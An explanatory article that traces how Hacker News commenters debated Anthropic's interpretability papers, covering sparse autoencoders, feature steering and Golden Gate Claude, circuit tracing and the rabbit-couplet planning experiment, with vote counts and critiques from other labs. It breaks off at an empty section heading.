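# How Hacker News received Anthropic's interpretability research

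## What did Anthropic publish, and what can Hacker News threads tell us about its reception?

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by what happens inside it. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, has published a series of interpretability papers, which it presents as safety work. AI developers want alignment, meaning that their systems reliably pursue what developers and users intend. At present they judge this mostly by watching what a model writes. Anthropic hopes that interpretability will eventually let developers monitor and steer a model from the inside.

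Programmers have argued about these papers on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion forum run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Much of the argument is about a technique called dictionary learning, which Anthropic adopted because the obvious way to interpret a neural network does not work.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model is a neural network, a chain of layers that each do arithmetic on a list of numbers and pass the result on. The list a layer produces while processing text is called its activation. In the simplest case, each number in the list is the output of one neuron, and researchers can record all of them. They could therefore try to understand the model by finding out what each neuron responds to.

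Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

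A likely cause is superposition, the subject of *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they rarely interfere with each other because most concepts are absent from most text.

Anthropic's researchers first tried to build networks without this problem by forcing small models to use very few neurons at a time, in the extreme case only one, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the right word in A and splits its probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the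 neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it tends to produce the neuron with two meanings. The remaining option was to train the model as usual and decode its activations afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning breaks an activation into a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic finds the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer neural network trained on recorded activations of the model.

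The first layer, the encoder, takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how strongly each feature $i$ is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the offset $b_i$ come from training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

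$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts both layers to make a loss as small as possible. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the loss, averaged over many activations, is

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction.

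A toy case shows what this buys. Take a layer with only two neurons and a model that has to keep track of three concepts: DNA sequences, Hebrew text and legal language. It can point them in three directions, 120 degrees apart:

- DNA: (1, 0)
- Hebrew: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Legal: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron gives −0.5 for both Hebrew and legal language, so its value alone does not distinguish them. In this example, the encoder uses the three directions as its weights, with offsets of zero. A DNA text has the activation (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. The autoencoder identifies the right concept, and the decoder rebuilds (1, 0) exactly.

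The penalty matters because other combinations of features also give (1, 0). DNA at strength 2, Hebrew at strength 1 and legal at strength 1 add up to the same activation, with no reconstruction error. But those strengths sum to 4 instead of 1, so the penalty is 4λ instead of λ, and training leads to the simpler combination.

The toy encoder fails when a text is full of both DNA and Hebrew. The activation is then (0.5, 0.87), and the encoder outputs each concept at half its true strength, so the method depends on concepts rarely occurring together. The penalty also makes the encoder underestimate strengths. If it gives a DNA text strength $f$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With λ at 0.2, the best output is 0.9, although the true strength is 1. Templeton and colleagues call this effect shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their autoencoders.

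### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2023 paper applied the method to a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer of 512 neurons, about the smallest language model that would make a real test. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. That set included features for DNA, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

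Anthropic tested whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons in general, or only in the chosen examples. A person scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, and the features scored much higher. The features also scored higher when one language model described each feature or neuron and another predicted, from the description alone, when it would be active. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

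The paper is more reserved. Its researchers looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them. They also took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Seven months later the team reported on a commercial product, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from its middle layer, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responds to many kinds of programming error, from misspelt variable names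 to division by zero, but not to typing errors in English prose. Others represent deception, power-seeking and flattery. The researchers cautioned that a model needs some representation of lying to read a novel, so having one does not mean that the model lies.

This picture of the model is far from complete. The rebuilt activations left up to 35% of the variance in the real ones unexplained. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left only about 12 million working features. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts need large dictionaries; the team estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features. Finding all the features in all the layers with these methods would take much more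 computing power than training Sonnet did. Templeton and colleagues also concede in the abstract that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether features capture what the model computes.

The feature names also need some care. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical commentary, points out that in Anthropic's own scoring, the bridge feature is plainly about the bridge when it is most active, but the median text that activates it is scored "irrelevant". Templeton and colleagues report the same decline in precision at low strengths and reply, in effect, that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a reasonable defence of the label if the feature is used to change the model's behaviour, but a weaker one if it is used as an alarm, because weak activations might then matter.

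### How steering works

Reading a feature shows only that it accompanies a concept. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change it and watch the output, which is called steering. In the 2024 paper the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on a text as far as the middle layer and take the activation there.
2. Pass it through the autoencoder, which splits it into the part the features can rebuild and a leftover error.
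3. Set one feature to a fixed strength, whatever the text, and rebuild the activation with that one change.
4. Add the leftover error back unaltered, and let the remaining layers carry on from the result.

This happens at every token. If $c$ is the chosen strength, the new activation is $\mathbf{x} + (c - f_i(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{d}_i$. In the toy case, suppose the Hebrew feature never exceeds 1 in ordinary text. Fixing it at 10 while the model reads about DNA moves the activation from (1, 0) to (−4, 8.7), so the later layers receive an activation dominated by the Hebrew feature.

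Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest strength they had seen in the autoencoder's training data, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They found that interesting results usually required values outside the normal range, perhaps because several related features rise together in ordinary text, while steering raises only one. They typically worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model tended to repeat one token forever. In a later test of 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, Anthropic found a "sweet spot" of steering strength shared by all 29. It used scores on a general-knowledge exam to check the model's abilities.

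Another way to steer a model, which takes less compute, is to average its activations on a few texts with a concept, subtract the average on a few texts without it, and add the difference to the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues compared this method with their features on seven concepts, and it matched the features on two and failed on five. But they had picked those seven because features worked on them, and they say that methods like this might do as well or better with more example texts. Dictionary learning has a clearer advantage in finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

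Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) announced a steered version of Sonnet that the public could use for 24 hours. With the bridge feature turned up, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. Steering changed only the model's activations while it ran, and left its weights as they were. Anthropic stressed that this was different from retraining the model on new data or using a system prompt (standing instructions added to every input) to tell it to play a part.

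### How Hacker News works, and what it voted for

Any registered user of Hacker News can submit a link, and other users can upvote it but not downvote it. A link's score, shown as points, raises its position on the front page, and its age lowers it, so a link that gets few votes in its first hours usually moves down the ranking. User flags and moderators' decisions also affect the ranking. Each link has a comment thread with nested replies. Readers vote on comments too, but only a comment's author can see its score. Most people write under pseudonyms, and nobody checks what they know about the subject.

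The scores below come from Plushcap's *Anthropic on HN*, a page of Hacker News submissions about the company, as of April 2026. Anthropic and its audience both grew a great deal over these years, so comparing raw scores from 2023 and 2025 would be misleading. The right-hand columns therefore add the Claude model launch closest in date.

| Interpretability submission | Date | Points | Nearest model launch | Points |
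|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposing language models into understandable components | 8 Oct 2023 | 445 | Claude 2.1 | 525 |
| Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model | 21 May 2024 | 198 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 665 |
| Golden Gate Claude | 23 May 2024 | 169 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 665 |
| Tracing the thoughts of a large language model | 27 Mar 2025 | 1,072 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | 2,127 |
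| Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools | 29 May 2025 | 161 | Claude 4 | 2,013 |
| Persona vectors | 3 Aug 2025 | 406 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 816 |
| Signs of introspection in large language models | 30 Oct 2025 | 182 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 729 |

Each of the seven interpretability posts scored lower than the launch next to it. Together they received 2,633 points, not much more than the 2,326 for the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 2023 post came close to the launch next to it, though, and "Tracing the thoughts" scored higher than the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, which had 1,038 points. "Tracing the thoughts" is about circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as a model turns a prompt into an answer.

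Interest continued into 2026. By August, Plushcap listed "A global workspace in language models" with 460 points and "Natural Language Autoencoders" with 370. The latter is about a method that turns activations into text. "Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model" had 191 points and "The assistant axis" had 127. For scale, the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June had 2,625. The scores of all four posts from 2025 appear to be settled, since they are the same in a June 2026 copy of Plushcap's list.

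The list is incomplete. It appears to cover only links to Anthropic's own website, while the full papers are on a separate site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. facts.dev's *Hackernews posts about Anthropic* includes a submission of the 2025 circuit-tracing paper from that site, which Plushcap lacks. The same happened in 2024. A comment in the Hacker News thread "Golden Gate Claude" (May 2024) links to another discussion, titled "Scaling Monosemanticity" after the paper, which has 122 comments. Readers therefore had at least three places to discuss the same research within three days, and 198 points probably understates their interest. The April list also missed a post on Anthropic's own site, "The assistant axis", which dates from January 2026 but appears only in the August copy.

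Plushcap gives no comment counts. The "Tracing the thoughts" thread had 196 comments by the end of its first day.

### What a thread can and cannot show

Hacker News threads are good evidence of which arguments programmers made about the research and whether anybody answered them, but not of how many programmers were persuaded.

Points measure attention more than agreement. People upvote a link because they admire the work, want to see others criticize it, or want to find it again later. A reader who thinks the paper is worthless and moves on doesn't affect the score. An upvote also doesn't mean that the voter has read the paper. In the Hacker News thread *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), the user marcelsalathe predicted that the paper would become a classic and admitted in the same sentence to having "only skimmed" it. Skimming is probably common, though it is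 unusual for someone to admit it.

Commenters are also self-selected. People with strong views about whether machines think, or about Anthropic as a company, have more reason to comment than people who found the paper mildly interesting. Most Hacker News readers are programmers, many of whom use these models at work, so even a perfect survey of them would not represent the public or researchers in the field.

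Counting comments for and against would not fix this, because a few persistent people can write a large part of a thread. Ten replies in a row may be two users arguing, but in a copy of the thread without user names, they look like ten separate opinions. The order of the comments helps only a little, because it depends on age as well as votes, and a reply to a prominent comment appears high on the page whether or not anyone thought the reply was right.

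## What did developers like and doubt in dictionary learning and Golden Gate Claude?

The high score of Anthropic's October 2023 post suggests that Hacker News readers were interested in dictionary learning before it reached a product. Outside the forum, the developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote in a short blog entry, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that Anthropic appeared to have made "a major breakthrough". A month later, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explained the paper to lay readers.

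In the May 2024 Hacker News thread "Scaling Monosemanticity", programmers discussed dictionary learning after it had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. One commenter had found the 2023 paper "highly surprising" and was surprised again that the method scaled to a production model. Another praised Anthropic's "commitment to publishing novel findings".

When somebody asked how users could adjust the features themselves, someone replied that Anthropic was withholding its steering tools for safety reasons, but that users could probably do the same with an open model by following the published method. Another commenter asked whether the paper gave enough code or detail to repeat the work on Llama 3, Meta's freely downloadable model. Two years later, Anthropic released interpretability models for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), the user zozbot234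 was glad to see the company "finally engage" with people who work on open models.

### What programmers wanted to do with it

Several commenters treated the features as controls. One imagined a "semantic equalizer" that would let users turn concepts up and down like the bass and treble on a stereo. The commenter guessed that it would work less well than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which adjusts everything at once towards the user's purpose. But it would need no training data, and it might keep working in long conversations where the effect of a prompt fades.

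Another commenter wanted to use the feature for bad code to produce matched examples of secure and insecure programs for training a better coding model. The paper gives this idea some support. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to a strongly negative value on a buggy program, Sonnet predicted the output of a correct program. With a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the program without the bug. They warn that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt, so this was far from a working tool.

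A third commenter was "much more interested in this as a tool for controllability" than in safety, and hoped to get rid of the "woke customer service tone" of commercial chatbots. Others suggested using it for role-play, or to save prompt space by turning up a feature instead of writing an instruction.

Much of the thread debated whether language models can understand or think. One enthusiast hoped the paper would end the claim that they are "just fancy autocomplete". A sceptic replied that the paper helps people understand models but doesn't show that models understand anything. The enthusiast's side pointed to features that respond to one concept across languages and in images, and asked what evidence would be enough. A long argument followed about whether a program that does nothing between prompts can think, and most of it didn't depend on Anthropic's research.

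### What users saw in Golden Gate Claude

In the 24-hour demo, the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every response. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked how to spend $10, and the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Users reported stranger answers in the Hacker News thread "Golden Gate Claude" (May 2024). One had asked how to change the carburetor in a 1968 Chevelle. The instructions began with closing the bridge, driving onto it and climbing partway up a tower to hang from the cables. They then included a warning that "it's actually not safe to change the carburetor here" and directions to drive across the bridge to a repair shop. Other users got answers that the capital of Australia is San Francisco and that the easiest way to work out a third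 of 555 is to drive slowly over the bridge. Someone who tried prompts from Semgrep, a tool that scans code for security flaws, got advice to protect a database password with fog. Willison, who got "Golden Gate" when he asked for pelican names, called the demo "absurdly fun and weird".

The thread probably overstates how badly Golden Gate Claude worked, because people post its funniest replies. One user reported that it still answered well on topics far from bridges, such as building a PC. The user also told it to avoid the bridge, threatened it with punishment and had it check its own answers. When asked for the countries of the European Union, it listed counties around the bridge, identified the mistake, tried again and failed again. The user disliked attributing feelings to language models but still found this hard to watch. The behaviour is consistent with how steering worked, which pushed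 every token towards the bridge, including in each new attempt, but left the model's weights unchanged, so it could still identify a wrong answer.

The model also gave Michael Jackson's birth year as 1927, ten years before the bridge opened. The date came before any mention of the bridge, and a commenter asked whether the model had already decided on a story that needed an earlier birth. The demo cannot settle this, because the bridge feature was high from the start of the reply and could have made dates near the bridge's construction more likely without any plan.

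### Are the features in the model, or in the autoencoder?

In the "Scaling Monosemanticity" thread, a commenter who admired the research asked whether the model had learned these features or the autoencoder had imposed them, in which case interpreting them would be like reading tea leaves. In the demo's thread, a commenter asked whether "concepts" was too generous a word, since nobody would use it for similar patterns in a fruit fly's neurons.

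One reply was that steering changes the output as the label predicts, so the features must be real. This is a good answer to the charge that the labels are entirely invented, because raising the bridge feature would not have produced the carburetor instructions if the feature had nothing to do with the bridge. But Anthropic raised it to ten times its normal maximum, and a direction that can push the model towards a topic at that strength may have little effect on ordinary text.

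Removing a feature that is active at its natural strength is a better test. One commenter had assumed that researchers would study models this way, as neurologists learn from brain damage, and Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* notes that researchers can silence or stimulate any neuron in a model. Templeton and colleagues did the same with features. They gave Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which it completes with "Sacramento". The features whose removal weakened that answer most included ones for Bryant, Los Angeles and California, although the sentence names neither the city nor the state. This suggests that the features help produce the answer and are not just patterns that people read into the model.

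The autoencoder's features may be useful without being the model's own units. Anthropic's smallest dictionary for Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two in its place, and the largest has eleven. The method doesn't determine which dictionary is the right one.

Commenters in the thread also debated at length whether two models would arrange concepts in the same way. One, "allergic" to talk of latent space (the space of possible activations), compared it to personal mind maps, which differ in arbitrary ways. Another predicted that two models of the same design, trained on separate halves of a large body of text, would develop similar structures, even if one had to be rotated to match the other. Bricken and colleagues had already compared two small models that started from different random weights, and found that features from one model resembled features from the other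 more than they resembled neurons in their own model.

Later work makes that result look less general. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. With 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs, and since the model hadn't changed, the differences came from the autoencoder.

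There is a similar disagreement about untrained models. Bricken and colleagues ran their method on a version of their small model with random weights. They found many features for single tokens and some they could not interpret, and concluded that training had created the richer features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger models with automated scoring, and features from random and trained models scored about equally well. The two findings may be compatible, because a feature that merely detects one word can get a high automated score. If so, a high score is poor evidence that a model has learned an idea.

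Anthropic's researchers did not claim more than this. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, they said they had no clear evidence that their features were the model's "true features", or all of them, and that features might be only a useful abstraction. The commenter who raised the question had similarly suggested that if changing a feature has an effect people can understand, it may not matter whether the feature was there beforehand. That is fair for someone building an equalizer, but a complete list of what a model represents would require the features to be the true ones and none to be missing, and the evidence for that is weak.

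### Was any of it new?

One commenter summarized the 2024 paper in four steps (use dictionary learning, find features, find their neighbours, turn them up and down) and said it sounded "mundane". Another said that Andrej Karpathy had covered the principles in a Stanford lecture eight years earlier. Others pointed out that Karpathy had looked at individual cells in much smaller networks of an older type, and that the lecture predated the superposition hypothesis, which is the reason for using dictionary learning.

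Anthropic called the work the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model", which is a claim about scale. The sceptics had a point about the method. Robert Aizi, a researcher who had trained sparse autoencoders, notes in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that the design had barely changed in eight months apart from its size. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues had also published the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper.

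The same complaint appeared in June 2026 in the Hacker News thread *LLMs are not the black box you were promised*. The user camelmel wrote that researchers had known of human-interpretable representations in language models since BERT, a 2018 Google model, and that most of the core work on circuits came from outside Anthropic. This is a useful correction for anyone who credits Anthropic with the whole field, though the field was still small when the 2024 paper appeared. Anthropic (2024) estimated that perhaps 50 people worked full-time on this kind of interpretability, and its own team had 17.

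A more technical version of the objection concerned the features that respond to one concept in several languages. A commenter thought this "trivially true", because anyone who finds an English feature and a French feature for the same thing can combine them. Nobody in the thread gave the obvious answer, which is that the autoencoder loses by combining unrelated directions. Suppose the model represented the bridge along one direction in English text and along another, at right angles to it, in French, each with length 1. A single feature halfway between them would respond to both languages. But its best reconstruction of either activation would leave half of the squared length unexplained:

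$$\left\|\mathbf{d}_{\text{En}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{d}_{\text{En}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{Fr}})\right\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the model used a different direction for each language, training with an ordinary sparsity penalty would favor two separate features, because they would fully reconstruct the activations. A single feature that reconstructs activations well in both languages is therefore evidence that the model uses a shared direction.

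### Shotgun or scalpel?

Anthropic described the change behind the demo as "precise, surgical". A commenter on the equalizer idea thought steering was, for now, more like "using a shotgun instead of a scalpel", and expected it to improve within a year or so. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic changed exactly one feature but the resulting model got the capital of Australia wrong.

Turning a feature up less does less damage but doesn't remove the problem. In Anthropic's later test of bias and ideology features, some also changed the model's answers on subjects their labels didn't suggest. The texts that activate a feature therefore don't fully predict what turning it up will do.

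In the demo's thread, a commenter said that a system prompt telling the model to talk about the bridge would be easier, though perhaps also easier to get around. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with other ways of steering two small Gemma models from Google. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive. Part of the problem was the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated features that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect the output, and found that few do both well. Keeping only features with a strong effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and brought it close to methods that need labelled examples.

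So the equalizer is feasible, but its inventor's guess was about right. For most users, a written instruction is cheaper and works better.

### Does dictionary learning scale?

Another commenter on the demo was impressed that Anthropic could locate and change a snippet of information, but found it "hard to believe" that the method would extend to more complex structures without even bigger models. The 2024 paper gives reasons to take this doubt seriously. The team estimated that finding features for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would take over 80 times as many working features as its largest dictionary had, for one layer alone.

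Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million figure is high because it includes features that never activated in the team's sample.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they put the rebuilt activations back into the model, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had evidently missed something important to GPT-4. Google DeepMind showed that covering a whole model is possible if the model is small. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained more than 400 autoencoders, including a set for every layer of two models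 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. This took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Aizi's main objections in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* would remain even with more features. One was that the bridge feature was imprecise when it activated weakly. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, he estimated that under 10% of its activations were strong enough to deserve the label. He also doubted that the method could find a feature specified in advance, rather than just turn up interesting ones. The missing London boroughs are an example, since the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for.

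Chris Olah, who leads the interpretability team, made his own list of problems in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from July of that year. A year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem. Now he saw five hurdles:

1. **Missing features.** Autoencoders extract only some of a model's features, and the rare ones may be out of reach.
2. **Cross-layer superposition.** A model may spread a feature over several layers, while an ordinary autoencoder sees only one.
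3. **Attention superposition.** The parts of a transformer that move information between tokens may also do several jobs in overlapping combinations.
4. **Interference weights.** Because feature directions overlap, some of the apparent connections between features are accidental and do no useful work.
5. **Zooming out.** A correct account of millions of small parts is still not an account of the model's behaviour as a whole.

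Only the first of these is mainly about the size of the dictionary. The commenter who doubted that the method would extend to "more complex structures" therefore raised a problem that the head of the team also considered unsolved.

The harshest assessment from another laboratory came in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They compared how well autoencoder features and a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples, could detect harmful requests to a chatbot. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. A single feature did much worse. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data but did less well on new kinds of request. Probes trained on the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder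 also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

This is strong evidence against using the features to detect a known danger, at least where labelled examples exist. It is less informative about whether the features can help find things that nobody has thought to label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

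Laboratories have not abandoned the tools either. When Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, a commenter in the May 2026 thread objected that Qwen, Alibaba's model family, deserved credit for already having a sparse autoencoder toolkit tuned to its own models. Programmers who asked in 2024 for tools they could run themselves now have several, though a release shows only that its developer thought the tools were worth building.

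Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them, and its method splits up the model's parameters instead. A commenter in the "Scaling Monosemanticity" thread made a similar point in May 2024, writing that Anthropic had found representations of concepts but that automatic discovery of the circuits connecting them was "still a bit off".

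## Did circuit tracing convince readers that a language model plans ahead?

Ten months after that comment, in March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for mapping those connections. The company presented one example, a rhyming couplet, as evidence that Claude plans ahead. In the Hacker News thread *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that month, readers argued about whether the experiment showed this and whether "plan" was the right word for what it did show.

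### How circuit tracing works

Models like Claude consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which use neurons to process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced those neurons with features by training a network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers while using only a few features at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers can follow how one feature influences another. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

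The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference. They also copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple multiplication:

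$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

$a_s$ is the strength of a source feature, $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to a target feature, and $A_{s \to t}$ is what the source contributes to the target's input. The target is active if the contributions it receives add up to more than a threshold.

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose (the numbers are invented) a Dallas feature has strength 2 and connects to a Texas feature with weight 1.5, and everything else contributes 0.5. The Texas feature then has an input of 3.5. With a threshold of 1, it is active. Without the Dallas feature, its input would be 0.5 and it would be off.

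An attribution graph shows every contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand. Anthropic estimated that understanding the result takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

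The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, researchers change the features inside Haiku itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

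### The rabbit experiment

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for rhyme and features for meaning combining only at the last word.

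Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word. Unlike the steering in Golden Gate Claude, this needed a change at only one token, the line break.

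The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line. They promoted the word "like" through features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit".

### Was it only one poem?

The harshest critic in the thread, aithrowawaycomm, had struggled with the papers and called them "pseudoacademic infomercials" with "no definitions, just vibes" and selective evidence. The commenter thought "rabbit" might have been active simply because the first line mentions a carrot. The "green" result seemed even worse to the commenter, who asked "What exactly was the plan?" if the poem no longer rhymed. The commenter also said Anthropic had made "zero effort" to repeat the experiment.

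The user og_kalu replied that it doesn't matter why the model chose "rabbit", only that the concept was present before the line began. The user also said the "green" line wasn't supposed to rhyme, because Anthropic had chosen the ending to see whether the rest of the line would adapt. The critic then asked why adding "green" destroyed the rhyme if removing "rabbit" left it intact, and why the model didn't write something like "green habit". The critic argued that ordinary next-word prediction could explain all this, and that two examples would have been better than one.

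og_kalu was right on most of these points. The carrot may explain why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit", but not why "habit" was a candidate. Removing "rabbit" leaves the rhyme features in place to supply another word, while injecting "green" overrides them. In the test of different tokens, the researchers also suppressed "habit" when they injected "green", so there is no reason to expect the model to write "green habit".

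Neither commenter mentioned that the paper repeats the injection on a random sample of 25 poems. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, it continued a verse about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green". The thread was discussing Anthropic's blog post, which leaves this test out.

The 70% figure shows that these features can control how a line ends, but not how often Haiku uses them without intervention. The researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. One of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so either their scoring was generous or the example is in the wrong place. In the thread, suddenlybananas thought "concept" was too loaded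 a term and that the model had at most planned a word, while TeMPOraL replied that language models represent concepts separately from the words for them. A rabbit feature that produces "hare" slightly supports TeMPOraL's view.

The complaint about selective evidence was fair, and the researchers had made it themselves. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they called their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample".

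### Does 50% mean chance?

The user miraculixx noticed that the replacement model has "a 50% accuracy" and compared this to tossing a coin. But the figure measures how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's, and random guesses would almost never match because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

The test was also harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy continuations, using only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. They ran it on a small 18-layer research model, not on Haiku, and left out the correction terms they add when studying a particular prompt.

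A sceptic could cite better numbers. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model but 21.7% for Haiku, the model in which the researchers studied the poem. Correction terms guarantee that the replacement matches Haiku exactly on a given prompt, so that match proves little. When the researchers changed features in both the original and the replacement, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph can therefore show the wrong intermediate steps. The couplet result is less vulnerable to this problem because Haiku itself generated the lines ending in "habit" and "green".

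### "An astronomer"

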